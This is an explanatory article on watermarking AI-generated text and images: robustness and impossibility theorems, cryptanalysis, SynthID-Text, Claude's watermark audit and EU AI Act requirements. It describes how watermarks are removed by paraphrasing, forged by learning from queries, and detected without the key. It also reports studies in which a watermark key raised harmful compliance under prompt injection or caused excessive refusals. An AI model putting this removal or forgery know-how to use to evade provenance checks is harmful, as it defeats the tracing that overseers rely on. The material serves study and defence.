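Another problem is that the theorem is about changes to individual bits, but people edit words. If the software encodes tokens as bits, replacing one word changes a whole group of related bits. With a variable-length encoding, flipping one bit could change every later word. Mazor and colleagues conclude that robustness to random bit errors has little clear meaning for paraphrased or redacted text.

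### Edits and ordinary prose

In 2024, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra published a watermarking scheme that withstands insertions and deletions. Each symbol in their code gives the position of a 1 within a block of an underlying binary codeword. Deleting a symbol removes a 1 without shifting the others, so the underlying code only has to correct a substitution. The watermark survives arbitrary edits to almost any fixed proportion of tokens. The scheme assumes the existence of a special kind of pseudorandom function that reads only a few bits of its input. It also requires the vocabulary size, and the entropy of enough of the tokens, to grow with the security parameter. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, call the entropy requirement unrealistic because ordinary text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

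Christ and colleagues proposed a different code. They start with a standard error-correcting code, shuffle the positions of each codeword, relabel the symbols at each position and add random errors. The shuffle and the relabelling are secret and stay the same for all codewords. Their permuted codes conjecture is that the results look random. The code has no small set of positions for an attacker to look for, so the best attack may take far longer than *n*^(log *n*) steps.

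The conjecture is new, and although Christ and colleagues gave it useful early scrutiny, it has received far less than learning parity with noise. They proved that the conjecture follows from an earlier one, permuted puzzles. They also proved that a number of codewords proportional to log *n* are statistically indistinguishable from random strings, though an attacker may see many more codewords than that. Finally, they showed that leaving out the shuffle, the relabelling or the errors makes the general conjecture false.

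If the conjecture holds, the watermark is undetectable and survives arbitrary edits to a fixed proportion of the text, even if the editor has the detection key and unlimited computing power. A provider could then publish the key so that anyone could check a text. But the guaranteed proportion is small. For an entropy of α bits per token, it is on the order of α⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms. At half a bit per token, α⁷ is less than 1%.

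That theorem, too, treats text as a string of bits, and Mazor and colleagues calculate that its entropy requirement grows with the size of a real model's vocabulary. They remove this dependence with a method that resembles one match of SynthID-Text's tournament. The software draws two candidate tokens from the model, and a secret function turns each into a bit. If the bits differ, the software keeps the token whose bit matches the codeword, and if they agree, it picks one of the two tokens at random. This preserves the model's probabilities for the same reason as before.

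The method works with one bit of entropy. If a token had a probability of at most one half, the two draws differ at least half the time, and two different tokens get different bits half the time. So in at least a quarter of such steps the software can choose the token whose bit matches the codeword, and in the rest it matches by luck half the time. This small excess over one half is enough for a pseudorandom code if the text is long. The theorem covers random substitutions of just under half of the tokens, including replacement with synonyms, as long as the editor fixes the rules for replacing each token before seeing the text. It requires a fixed proportion of tokens in some long passage to have at least one bit of empirical entropy. Under the permuted codes conjecture, Mazor and colleagues also get robustness to a small proportion of arbitrary edits, but the entropy must then be spread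 through the whole text, because an editor could otherwise concentrate the edits on the one passage that has enough entropy.

### Users who return, collude or forge

Until 2024 the robustness theorems covered one response to one prompt. Cohen and colleagues observed that "no user issues just one prompt", and that the existing definitions did not guarantee a detectable mark in text assembled from a whole conversation. They defined robustness for users who choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers, and proved that the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir has it. They only conjectured the same for the schemes of Christ and Gunn and of Golowich and Moitra. An earlier version of their paper claimed that, for certain schemes, single-response robustness implies this stronger property, but they withdrew the claim as incorrect. Omar Alrabiah and colleagues later modified Christ and Gunn's code to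 tolerate attackers who see many codewords and can query the decoder.

Cohen and colleagues also showed how to trace text to a user. The provider gives each user a number and holds two keys for every binary digit, one for 0 and one for 1. It marks the user's text with the keys that match the digits of their number. For 180 million users, 28 digits are enough, so the provider tests 56 keys instead of 180 million. If several users mix their outputs, an additional code identifies at least one of them. Tracing needs longer excerpts than simple detection, and the required length grows with roughly the square of the number of colluders.

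Tracing makes forgery more serious because a forged mark could incriminate someone. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) observe that earlier unforgeable watermarks contained ordinary digital signatures, which stop verifying after a small change. If any altered text counted as a forgery, a watermark could not be both unforgeable and robust to edits. So they count a text as a forgery only if it is far from everything the attacker saw.

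One scheme divides the text into blocks and hides a signature of each block in the next. The signature covers a special kind of hash that lets a verifier check whether a new block is close to the original. To forge a mark, an attacker would have to break the signature scheme or find two distant blocks that the hash wrongly treats as close. Small edits do not count as forgery, even one that changes "guilty" to "innocent", but the detector can also recover the original wording so that a reader can judge the change.

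The guarantee covers substitutions within blocks, but an insertion can misalign all the later blocks. The final block is unsigned, so the unforgeability guarantee excludes it. The version with a secret detection key tolerates a fixed proportion of substitutions, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. The public version treats a hash function as random, and the proportion it tolerates shrinks as the security parameter grows. Both versions need high-entropy text.

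The table compares the schemes. A numerical guarantee here is a false-positive rate that a user can calculate for a given text.

| Scheme | Edits covered by a theorem | Entropy needed | Who can detect | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | None; the signal fades gradually | Some spread at each token | Key holder | Numerical |
| Aaronson's rule | None | Enough in total over the text | Key holder | Numerical |
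| SynthID-Text | None; tests only | Enough in total over the text | Key holder | Numerical |
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Any, if one long passage stays intact | Little per token, but enough in that passage | Key holder | Asymptotic |
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions below one half; random deletions with an extra assumption | High; grows with the vocabulary | Key holder | Asymptotic |
| Golowich and Moitra | Arbitrary edits to almost any fixed proportion | Very high; grows with the security parameter | Key holder | Asymptotic |
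| Christ and colleagues | Arbitrary edits to a small fixed proportion | Any fixed amount per binary token | Key holder, or anyone if the key is published | Asymptotic |
| Mazor and colleagues | Random substitutions below one half | One bit in a fixed proportion of tokens | Key holder | Asymptotic |
| Lin and colleagues | Substitutions within aligned blocks | High | Key holder, or anyone in the public version | Asymptotic |

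### The corruption threshold

In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found the exact limit on how much damage any watermark could survive when errors affect each symbol independently. For an alphabet of *q* symbols, the threshold is 1 − 1/*q*, which is one half for bits.

To prove this, suppose an attacker replaces every symbol of a marked string with a random one. Each new symbol equals the old one with probability 1/*q*, so about 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols change. The result is a uniformly random string, independent of the key. A detector robust to this much damage has to flag such strings, so it cannot also have a good false-positive bound. The argument requires no hardness assumption and applies to attackers of any strength. Loosening the false-positive bound hardly helps, because a detector that may wrongly flag half of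 all random strings must still miss about half of the strings damaged in this way.

Francati and colleagues give a simple code that works below the threshold. The key is the codeword, and the detector counts how many symbols differ from it. This code would not make an undetectable watermark, because it produces the same string every time. For random bit errors, though, Christ and Gunn's codes reach the same limit and are also pseudorandom.

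The threshold matters less in practice for words than for bits. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to Cohen and colleagues, and for an alphabet of that size the threshold is 99.999%. Replacing that many words at random would leave almost none of the original text. The threshold can matter when a scheme stores its codeword in bits that an editor can change without visible harm, as some image watermarks do.

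Francati and colleagues tested one of these, which Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song designed for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator starts from an array of 16,384 random numbers, and the watermark sets their signs according to a codeword. To read the mark, software reconstructs the array from the picture, getting about 10% of the signs wrong even when the picture hasn't been edited. The decoder still worked after noise, blur and colour adjustments, which raised the error rate to at most 26%, and after heavy JPEG compression, which raised it to 32% and visibly damaged the picture.

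Cropping a thin border and resizing the picture was much more effective. In more than a thousand trials the error rate was close to 50%, and the decoder never recovered the codeword, although the pictures looked almost unchanged. Resizing alone gave an error rate of about 12%. Francati and colleagues attribute the difference to the two steps together placing the picture on a new grid, which changes the signs the software computes from it.

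The experiment shows that an ordinary edit can bring this watermark close to the theoretical limit, but it is weaker evidence that the edit removes the mark completely. The results are for the decoder that recovers the codeword, and Francati and colleagues describe a separate detector as more reliable. Cropping also does not cause the independent errors that the theorem assumes. In the one example they show in detail, 48.07% of the 16,384 signs had flipped. That is about five standard deviations below the half expected by chance, so someone who knew the exact codeword could still have recognised it. The real detector does not know the codeword, because every image gets a new one.

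A similar counting argument applies to text with little entropy. Mazor and colleagues imagine asking a model for a long series of coin flips, written as "Zero" or "One". By changing at most half of the tokens, an editor can reach at least half of all possible series. So either some such change removes the watermark, or the detector flags a random series at least half the time. Their scheme stays within this limit because its guarantee covers random replacement of less than half of the tokens.

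### *Watermarks in the Sand*

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, lets the attacker make any number of edits, as long as the final answer is as good as the original. The theorem assumes the attacker has two tools, called oracles. A quality oracle judges whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. A perturbation oracle makes a small random change that has a reasonable chance of preserving quality.

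Francati and colleagues describe the attack as a walk through a graph of possible answers. The attacker repeatedly changes the answer, keeping each change only if the quality oracle accepts the result. If the graph is well connected, the answer reached after enough steps barely depends on the starting point and is effectively a random good answer. Since neither of the two oracles depends on the key, the false-positive bound limits the chance that the detector flags this answer. A detector with a lower false-positive rate is therefore more vulnerable to the attack.

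Both tools are open to question. A real judge makes mistakes, and small losses in quality that it misses could add up over hundreds of steps. The changes must also be able to lead from one good answer to another through acceptable text. A short factual question may have only a few good answers, with no acceptable text between them, and a computer program may stop working after almost any small change. The theorem gives no general number of steps needed to remove the mark, and Francati and colleagues note that it sets no exact condition for when the mark disappears.

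Christ and colleagues observe that a strong enough attacker could write an unmarked answer without using the watermarked model at all. If the attack needed such an attacker, the theorem would be true but of little interest. Zhang and colleagues reply that judging a text and changing a few words are easier than writing it, so a weaker model can do both. This is plausible for essays and news articles, where there are many good answers and slightly altered versions are often equally good. It will become more plausible for other tasks as freely available models improve. Cohen and colleagues accept the impossibility result but think watermarks can still be useful, because even a little extra work makes abuse harder. None of these theorems measures that extra work.

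### Why ordinary cryptography is not enough

Designers would prefer to build pseudorandom codes from trusted components, such as AES or a standard hash function. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) proves that no standard black-box construction from such components can produce a pseudorandom code that tolerates a fixed rate of random errors. A black-box construction uses a component only through its inputs and outputs, as most practical designs do. The result also covers constructions from public-key encryption and much more exotic tools.

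A simple code shows why it is hard to hide a pattern that also survives noise. The sender writes a random string *r* followed by a keyed function of *r*, then repeats this with many new strings. The key holder looks for any pair that still matches. The strings must be long, or the same *r* will come up twice and reveal the pattern. But a long pair rarely survives noise intact. If *r* and its partner have 128 bits each, the chance that all 256 bits survive an error rate of 1% is about 8%, which is enough if there are many pairs. At an error rate of 20%, the chance is less than one in 10^24.

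Garg and colleagues showed that no other arrangement avoids the problem. They model the trusted component as a table of random answers that the writer and the detector can both consult. The two parties can include in their key the few answers that the detector looks up often. Noise makes it very unlikely that both parties will look up the same entry among the rest, so the remaining table gives them no shared information and they could do without it. But a code that used only a short key and did not rely on a hard computational problem could not hide its pattern from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

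The theorem shows that pseudorandom codes need either a more specific assumption, such as learning parity with noise or the permuted codes conjecture, or a construction that uses the inner workings of its components. The confidence that cryptographers have gained in AES over decades therefore does not extend to a watermark built from such a code. The theorem does not show that these codes are insecure or impossible.

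### Why the theorems do not conflict

The positive theorems apply only when the editor stays within certain limits, and the negative ones cover editors who have no such limits or exceed them. Christ and Gunn's scheme tolerates random errors in less than half of the bits, while the corruption threshold concerns errors in more than half. Golowich and Moitra's scheme can tolerate far more edits because its large alphabet moves the threshold close to 100%. The walk in *Watermarks in the Sand* can replace nearly every word, which exceeds all of these limits.

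The watermarking schemes are also consistent with the black-box separation. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark needs only a one-way function because it relies on an intact passage, so it is not a code that survives a fixed rate of errors. The schemes that survive such errors all make stronger assumptions.

These theorems limit the editor only by the number of symbols changed. A paraphrase can replace most of the words in an essay while keeping its argument, and the positive theorems then give no guarantee.

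## Laboratory attacks on watermarks that come with proofs

Researchers have attacked several of these watermarks, some by calculation and others by experiment. An attack's implications for a proof depend on which property the attack breaks. The proof that pseudorandom codes are undetectable gives no numbers, but cryptanalysis can supply them. SynthID-Text has no theorem about forgery or removal, so experiments are the only evidence on either.

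### Pseudorandom codes at practical sizes

In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much computation it would take to attack Christ and Gunn's codes at code lengths that language and image models could use.

They examined a version of the code with two keys. Anyone with the public key can embed the watermark, but detecting it should require the secret list of parity checks. The attacker in their paper always has the public key.

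Two of the three attacks target undetectability. One recovers a few of the secret checks, which is enough to tell marked output from unmarked. The other exploits a flaw in key generation that sometimes produces weak keys. With a weak key, two positions in every codeword carry the same bit before noise is added, and this regularity makes the watermark detectable.

The third attack is on robustness. A codeword already contains errors before anyone edits the output. If 10% of its bits are wrong and an editor changes a random 20%, a few of the changes correct earlier errors, and the total comes to 26%. An attacker who knows which bits are wrong can change only the correct ones, which raises the total to 30% and may be more than the decoder can handle. Nearly all the effort in this attack goes into finding the existing errors.

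The table shows how many operations it takes to attack a text watermark with codewords of 2^17 (131,072) bits. All figures are in bits, so 20 means 2^20 operations. The target is the security level that Wang and colleagues assigned to each setting.

| Positions per check | Target | Detection by recovering checks | Detection through a weak key | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 72.2 |
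| 5 | 78 | 36.8 | 27.2 | 73.5 |
| 7 | 107 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 73.6 |
| 10 | 148 | 72.8 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| 14 | 202 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 73.4 |

With three positions per check, detection takes roughly 2^22 (about four million) operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. At this length, nearly every key is weak if the checks cover three or four positions, about one in 15 is weak with five, and about one in 830,000 is weak with seven. The figures in the weak-key column include the work of searching many keys for a weak one, so they apply to an attacker who is willing to break any provider's watermark. An attacker targeting one particular provider would usually fail at the larger check sizes.

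Removing the watermark always takes fewer than 2^75 operations, whatever the check size. But a million machines, each doing a billion operations a second, would still need about six months to find the errors in a single text. Paraphrasing the text would take far less work.

The image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song has shorter codewords, of 2^14 bits, and checks on three to seven positions. Wang and colleagues estimate that detecting it takes fewer than 2^46 operations for each of these check sizes, or less than a day at a billion operations per second. Gunn, Zhao and Song measured security by the number of possible checks, which would give about 86 bits for seven positions. They had also trained an image classifier to look for the watermark, and it could not tell marked images from unmarked ones. This was poor evidence of undetectability, because the classifier was unlikely to discover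 parity checks.

### Why the theorem survives

None of these results contradicts Christ and Gunn's theorem. In the theorem, the checks grow with the codeword, which makes the checks harder to find and weak keys rarer. The watermark's guarantee covers random errors, so it does not apply to the removal attack, in which the attacker chooses which bits to change.

Designers can't just make the checks larger, because noise drowns out a large check. Wang and colleagues found a mistake in the original calculation of the largest usable size. For codewords of 2^17 bits with 7.4% of the bits wrong, the correction lowers the limit from 19 positions to 14. The size listed for the text scheme, log *n* positions, would be 17 here, which exceeds the corrected limit.

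Real text is noisier, and in the experiments on a language model about 20% of the recovered bits were wrong. According to the corrected formula, at that error rate each check on a codeword of 2^17 bits can cover at most four positions. With checks that small, detection takes about 2^23 operations. The theorem remains true, but at this length no choice of parameters gives both a working detector and a hidden watermark.

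### Tests on DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues also built the text watermark, using a small DeepSeek model and answers of 1,024 tokens. Even before any attack, the watermark's own detector found nothing at the model's normal temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are). At a temperature of 1.4 it detected the watermark in 60% of the texts, but the model was mixing languages in its answers, and at 1.6 and above the text was nearly unreadable.

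They ran their attacks at 1.8 anyway. By recovering checks, they identified 61% of the marked texts when each check covered three positions and 98% when it covered four, with no false alarms. These success rates matter little for text, because no provider would sell answers generated at 1.8. The more important finding is that ordinary prose did not have the entropy the theorem requires.

The image watermark works on normal pictures, so the attacks on it matter more. With three positions per check, the two detection attacks identified 93% and 96% of marked Stable Diffusion images, again with no false alarms. They still worked when the attacker read the codeword from the picture with a different model from the provider's. With four positions, only 2.3% of keys were weak. The other attack recovered checks for 79% of keys but then identified only two thirds of the marked images. The removal attack,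 tested on 100 images with three positions per check, erased the watermark from 67% of them when it could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and from 96% when the limit was 16.

### The proposed repairs

A new way of generating keys makes weak keys extremely rare. It takes more computation, but only once per key. For images, Wang and colleagues recommend adding more noise to the codeword, because the designers add so little that an attacker can find the errors with little computation. They also recommend dropping the feature that recovers a hidden message from the image, because that feature requires small checks.

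The third repair is a longer codeword. Even a codeword of 2^24 bits would give at most 122 bits of security against removal. Embedding it in text would take more than 500,000 tokens, even on the generous assumption of 32 bits per token. The longest output limit that Wang and colleagues cite is 32,768 tokens, and the largest image model they consider can hold only 2^16 bits. They conclude that 128-bit security is not currently achievable.

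It is less clear that a watermark needs 128 bits. Encrypted messages may have to stay secret for decades, while a watermark on an essay only has to take more effort to remove than the essay is worth. Wang and colleagues suggest that image watermarks might aim for robustness alone and drop undetectability. The permuted codes that Christ, Golowich and others proposed in the same month might also help, but it will be unclear whether they do better at practical sizes until cryptanalysts have tried to break them.

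### Forging and removing SynthID-Text's mark

An attacker who can learn a watermark's patterns from examples can forge it without solving a hard computational problem. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev sent many queries to a watermarked model and used the answers to imitate green-list watermarks. More than 80% of their forgeries succeeded. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (2024), Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev then applied the same method to SynthID-Text on a seven-billion-parameter model.

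A forgery counted as successful if GPT-4 rated the text as good and a detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand identified it as watermarked. The success rate was 4% after 30,000 queries and 15% after 90,000. A second type of detector, trained on examples, reduced the 15% rate to 5%. The forgeries also contained statistical traces that could reveal them as forgeries, more reliably in longer texts.

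Much of SynthID-Text's resistance to forgery comes from its longer context. Its scores depend on the four preceding tokens, while the simplest green list depends on only one, so a forger has far more combinations to learn. The tournament and the rule that turns the watermark off when a context repeats also made forgery harder.

The same design makes the watermark easier to remove. When each score depends on four preceding tokens, changing one token can spoil five scores, compared with two for the simplest green list. An ordinary paraphrasing model removed SynthID-Text's mark from texts of about 1,000 tokens in more than 90% of attempts while keeping the meaning. It succeeded in only 2% and 26% of attempts against two green-list schemes, but attackers who first learned those watermarks from queries succeeded in 90% and 85%.

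A later comparison, *Vaporizer* (2026), tested SynthID-Text, a publicly detectable watermark and Provable Robust Watermarking, which has a robustness theorem. All three could lose their marks to readily available rewriting methods, though rewriting on that scale goes beyond the edits that the theorem covers. Small edits weakened SynthID-Text's signal faster than the provably robust scheme's, but erasing SynthID-Text's signal completely took heavier rewriting. An attack on SynthID-Text counted as successful only if it pushed the score below 0.5, which is a strict standard because unmarked text already averaged 0.501. Many texts that counted as still marked would probably have escaped a detector with a low false-positive rate.

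More recent work on image watermarks considers attackers who can query the detector. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) studies attacks and defenses in this setting for image schemes that include pseudorandom codes. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves security against attackers who submit their queries in batches.

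### Detecting a watermark from outside

SynthID-Text does not promise to be undetectable, and tests can detect it on an open model. Thibaud Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues had designed these tests, which cover three families of watermarks and need only prompts and responses. When Jovanović and colleagues ran them on a model they had marked with SynthID-Text, the test for green-list schemes consistently detected the watermark. The test works because, with a fixed key, the same few preceding words always favour the same next words. They found no reliable sign of a watermark in the Gemini 1.5 API, which is consistent with Google's statement that it marked only the app and the website.

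Anthropic says Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried the green-list test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations, and the test never found the watermark.

A small programming choice could explain this. The test asks the model to copy a phrase and then pick a word. If the software treats phrases in the user's prompt as contexts it has already seen, it turns the watermark off for the word being tested. Desyatirikov made this change to an open model, and the test could no longer detect the watermark, even though it was still active elsewhere. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Claude works this way.

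In a redesigned test, changing only the last digit of a long number shifted Fable's preference among four words by up to 57 percentage points. The shift was 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, both of which Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. An open model with no watermark also shifted by 59 points in the same test.

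Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed both comparison models as watermarked. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 to 47 points. It refused none of the prompts, and its pattern was close to Fable's. An ordinary preference for certain digits would be unlikely to appear in an existing model just when its provider watermarked it. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift, which remains unexplained.

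### One key and a model's guardrails

A fixed key that favours some words over others could also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Reports of this in September 2026 trace back to *The Provenance Tax*, a research post by Lasso Security, which sells AI security products. The post describes changes in refusals and in how AI agents use software tools, and calls the effect "model- and key-dependent".

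This sounds as if it contradicts the proof that SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It does not, because the proof averages over keys. Suppose that at some point in an answer the model would begin a refusal with probability 90% and begin to comply with probability 10%. The watermark draws two candidates and keeps the one to which the key gives the higher score:

- For half of all keys the scores are equal, and the chance of refusing stays at 90%.
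- For a quarter of keys refusing scores higher. It then wins unless both candidates comply, so its chance is 99%.
- For the remaining quarter complying scores higher. Refusing wins only if both candidates refuse, so its chance is 81%.

The average is exactly 90%, as the theorem requires. But if a provider happens to have a key of the last kind, the chance of compliance at that point rises from 10% to 19% for as long as it keeps the key. More rounds strengthen the effect. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes a common toolkit that uses 30 rounds. With that many, most keys would make the model almost always refuse or almost always comply at that point, and about one key in ten would make it comply.

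The direction of each shift depends on the few words just before the choice. Over many varied prompts the shifts largely cancel, so a model's overall refusal rate may hardly change even though its answers to individual requests do. Lasso Security therefore reports overall scores and also compares pairs of responses, with and without the watermark. If many conversations reach the choice through the same few words, the shifts go in the same direction and add up.

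The measurements are less convincing than the arithmetic. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that the company tested seven models on a standard set of tool-calling tasks, and six scored lower on some tasks when watermarked. Blanco (2026), in *Watermarking IA*, gives second-hand figures for refusals by the model Gemma-3-27b. Under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads, the share of responses that changed rose from 6.0% to 23.5%. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

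A model with no watermark also changes its answers when asked again, so changed responses alone don't show harm. In the example above, two ordinary draws would disagree 18% of the time. Lasso Security says that on some models the watermark changed more responses than a change of temperature did. A new random seed is a more direct comparison, because it gives a fresh draw from the same model. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) made that comparison for prose on two open models in *Watermarks Without Verification*. SynthID-Text changed a standard measure of the text's predictability by 0.3% on each model, while a new seed alone changed it by 1.5% on one of them. That result does not settle the question about guardrails, because the study excluded any prompt that a model refused.

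Verma (2025) had already measured safety in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, testing two watermarks on several models. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others refused too much. Generating two to four watermarked answers and letting a separate model choose the best largely restored the original behaviour. This remedy gives up the distortion-free guarantee, because the chosen answer no longer follows the model's own probabilities. To learn how its watermark affects refusals, a provider has to run its safety tests with the key it actually uses.

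### Choices made in the laboratory

Christ and Gunn left many of the text scheme's parameters open, so Wang and colleagues had to choose them. Several of their choices favour the defender. They allowed 32 bits per token, although the vocabulary of the model they tested needs only 18, and they assumed that every answer reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Most answers are shorter, so their ceiling of 75 bits is probably too high for everyday use.

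Giving the attacker the public key has the opposite effect. A regulator might want to share that key so that many companies could embed a watermark that only the regulator can detect. But a provider that marks only its own output can keep both keys secret. All three attacks, as published, use the public key, so the costs in the table do not apply to such a provider.

In the forgery experiments, Jovanović and colleagues used a method designed for other watermarks and did not tune it to SynthID-Text. They succeeded 15% of the time with 90,000 queries, so a better method or more queries might achieve a higher rate. The removal results are more likely to apply elsewhere, because an attacker can use an ordinary paraphraser without knowing the key or the model.

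Tests on open models can also mislead in the other direction. In the audit of Claude, a test that worked on a local copy found nothing on the real service. Anthropic's detector could determine whether a particular response is watermarked, and Desyatirikov has asked for access to it.

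## Watermarks in public use

Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026. Both use SynthID-Text or a version of it.

### The Gemini test

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a live test that Google ran before adopting the watermark. A random fraction of users' queries went to a watermarked model, and an equal number went to the same model without the watermark. The researchers compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

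The theorem guarantees unchanged quality only on average over keys, so it was worth testing a working system. Because Google assigned queries at random, its test is good evidence that the watermark did not make typical answers worse. But the ratings pooled all kinds of questions, and the test could have missed a change limited to a few kinds, such as requests a model should refuse. The watermark also makes a model's answers to the same question less varied, which someone rating one answer at a time would not see.

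Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on open models with two to seven billion parameters, not in the live test, using a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts. They note that larger and more advanced models tend to put more of the probability on a single next word, which leaves less room for a watermark. Detection rates may therefore be lower for Gemini or Claude than for these small models.

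### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic named its method on 14 August in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. It has since extended the watermark to older models, and its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 models that support it. Six of these may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings. One of the six, Haiku 4.5, showed almost no sign of a watermark in the November tests. If the tester changed those settings, that would explain the result.

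According to Anthropic, a positive result means Claude was probably involved with the text. It can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model or a Claude model from before the change could have produced it.

Anthropic also says the watermark is weak or missing in short passages, which contain too few word choices, and in factual passages, which leave little freedom in wording. For example, only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Most code is similarly constrained. Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will.

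The strength of the watermark depends on how many words Claude chose freely, regardless of who supplied the ideas. When Claude proofreads an essay, it may return a fresh copy of the whole text, but each next word in a copied sentence is nearly certain, so only the corrections can carry the watermark. A translation carries the watermark even though a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could give those drafts an AI signature.

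The table compares Anthropic's claims with the properties that a theorem could support.

| Claim | Relevant property | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark does not affect quality | Distortion-freeness | A theorem that averages over keys, the Gemini test and Anthropic's internal tests |
| Readers cannot notice the pattern | Weaker than undetectability | Human ratings; a program can find SynthID-Text on an open model without the key |
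| A mark means Claude was probably involved | False-positive bound and unforgeability | A calculable bound for some detectors; no theorem about forgery |
| Light editing probably leaves the mark in place | Robustness | Experiments only |
| The mark does not identify the user | None of the five | Anthropic's description of its own system |

A forged watermark would make text that Claude never touched test positive. *Provenance, Not Proof*, an analysis from the United Nations University (UNU), warns that researchers put fake marks on human writing for less than $50. However, they attacked green-list schemes, and UNU published its analysis before Anthropic named its method. The same research group had much less success against SynthID-Text, so the risk to Claude is probably smaller than UNU suggests, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

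### What European law requires

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that they are artificial. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

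Unlike a robustness theorem, Article 50 does not specify which edits the mark must survive. It also does not describe an attacker or set a maximum false-positive rate. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because the impossibility result in *Watermarks in the Sand* suggests that no provider could comply with a law that required complete robustness.

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June, and companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories can rely on its measures to show compliance, while other providers must show that their own measures are adequate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Most other content needs at least two kinds of marking, but text needs only one because text cannot carry metadata.

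According to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026), the Code requires providers to test whether the mark is reliable across texts of different lengths and subjects, and whether it survives word substitution, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and adversarial attacks. These tests supply part of a threat model, but the requirements listed in the paper put no figure on the attacker's queries or computing power, the share of marks that must survive or the rate of false accusations. The paper describes compliance as a matter of developing standards and supervisory practice, with no single statutory threshold.

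The 200-token rule determines when a provider must add a watermark, but it doesn't guarantee that the watermark can be detected. Suppose an editor replaces each token independently with probability *d*. Each SynthID-Text score depends on five tokens, so it keeps its signal with probability (1 − *d*)^5, which is 59% at *d* = 10%. Because the detector cannot distinguish the scores that still carry a signal, the length of text it needs grows with the inverse square of this probability. At *d* = 10%, it needs about 2.9 times as much text.

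Delbianco and colleagues simulated a simple watermark with one round of SynthID-Text's tournament. Their detector classified the evidence as supporting a watermark, not supporting one, or inconclusive. They set it to wrongly report a watermark in 1% of unwatermarked texts. After 10% of the tokens had been changed, it identified 24% of watermarked texts that were 200 tokens long and 90% of those that were 3,200 tokens long. Results were inconclusive for about two thirds of the 200-token texts. The full SynthID-Text method uses more rounds and gets more evidence from each token, so these figures don't predict how well Anthropic's or Google's detector works.

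According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November, 103 of them for the section on providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Signing doesn't show that a company already watermarks its text. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI's marking focused mainly on images and audio. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to enforce on open models, which people run on their own computers.

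### Reading a flag as proof

Anthropic's explanation says that someone with the key can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". A false-positive bound does not provide that probability. When a teacher checks students' work, the share of flagged texts that came from Claude also depends on how many of the students use Claude.

Suppose a school checks 10,000 short answers, of which 500 are lightly edited Claude text and the rest have no watermark. Anthropic has not published its detector's error rates, so this example uses the simulation's rates of 24% detection and 1% false positives. The detector would flag 120 of the 500 Claude texts and 95 of the 9,500 others. If the school treated every flag as proof, it would be wrong in 95 of 215 cases, or 44%.

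A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations, but the detector would also find fewer marked texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would detect only about 7% of them, according to a normal approximation. It would then flag about 35 Claude texts and 10 others, so roughly a fifth of the accusations would still be wrong. Longer texts can improve both rates at once because they contain more evidence.

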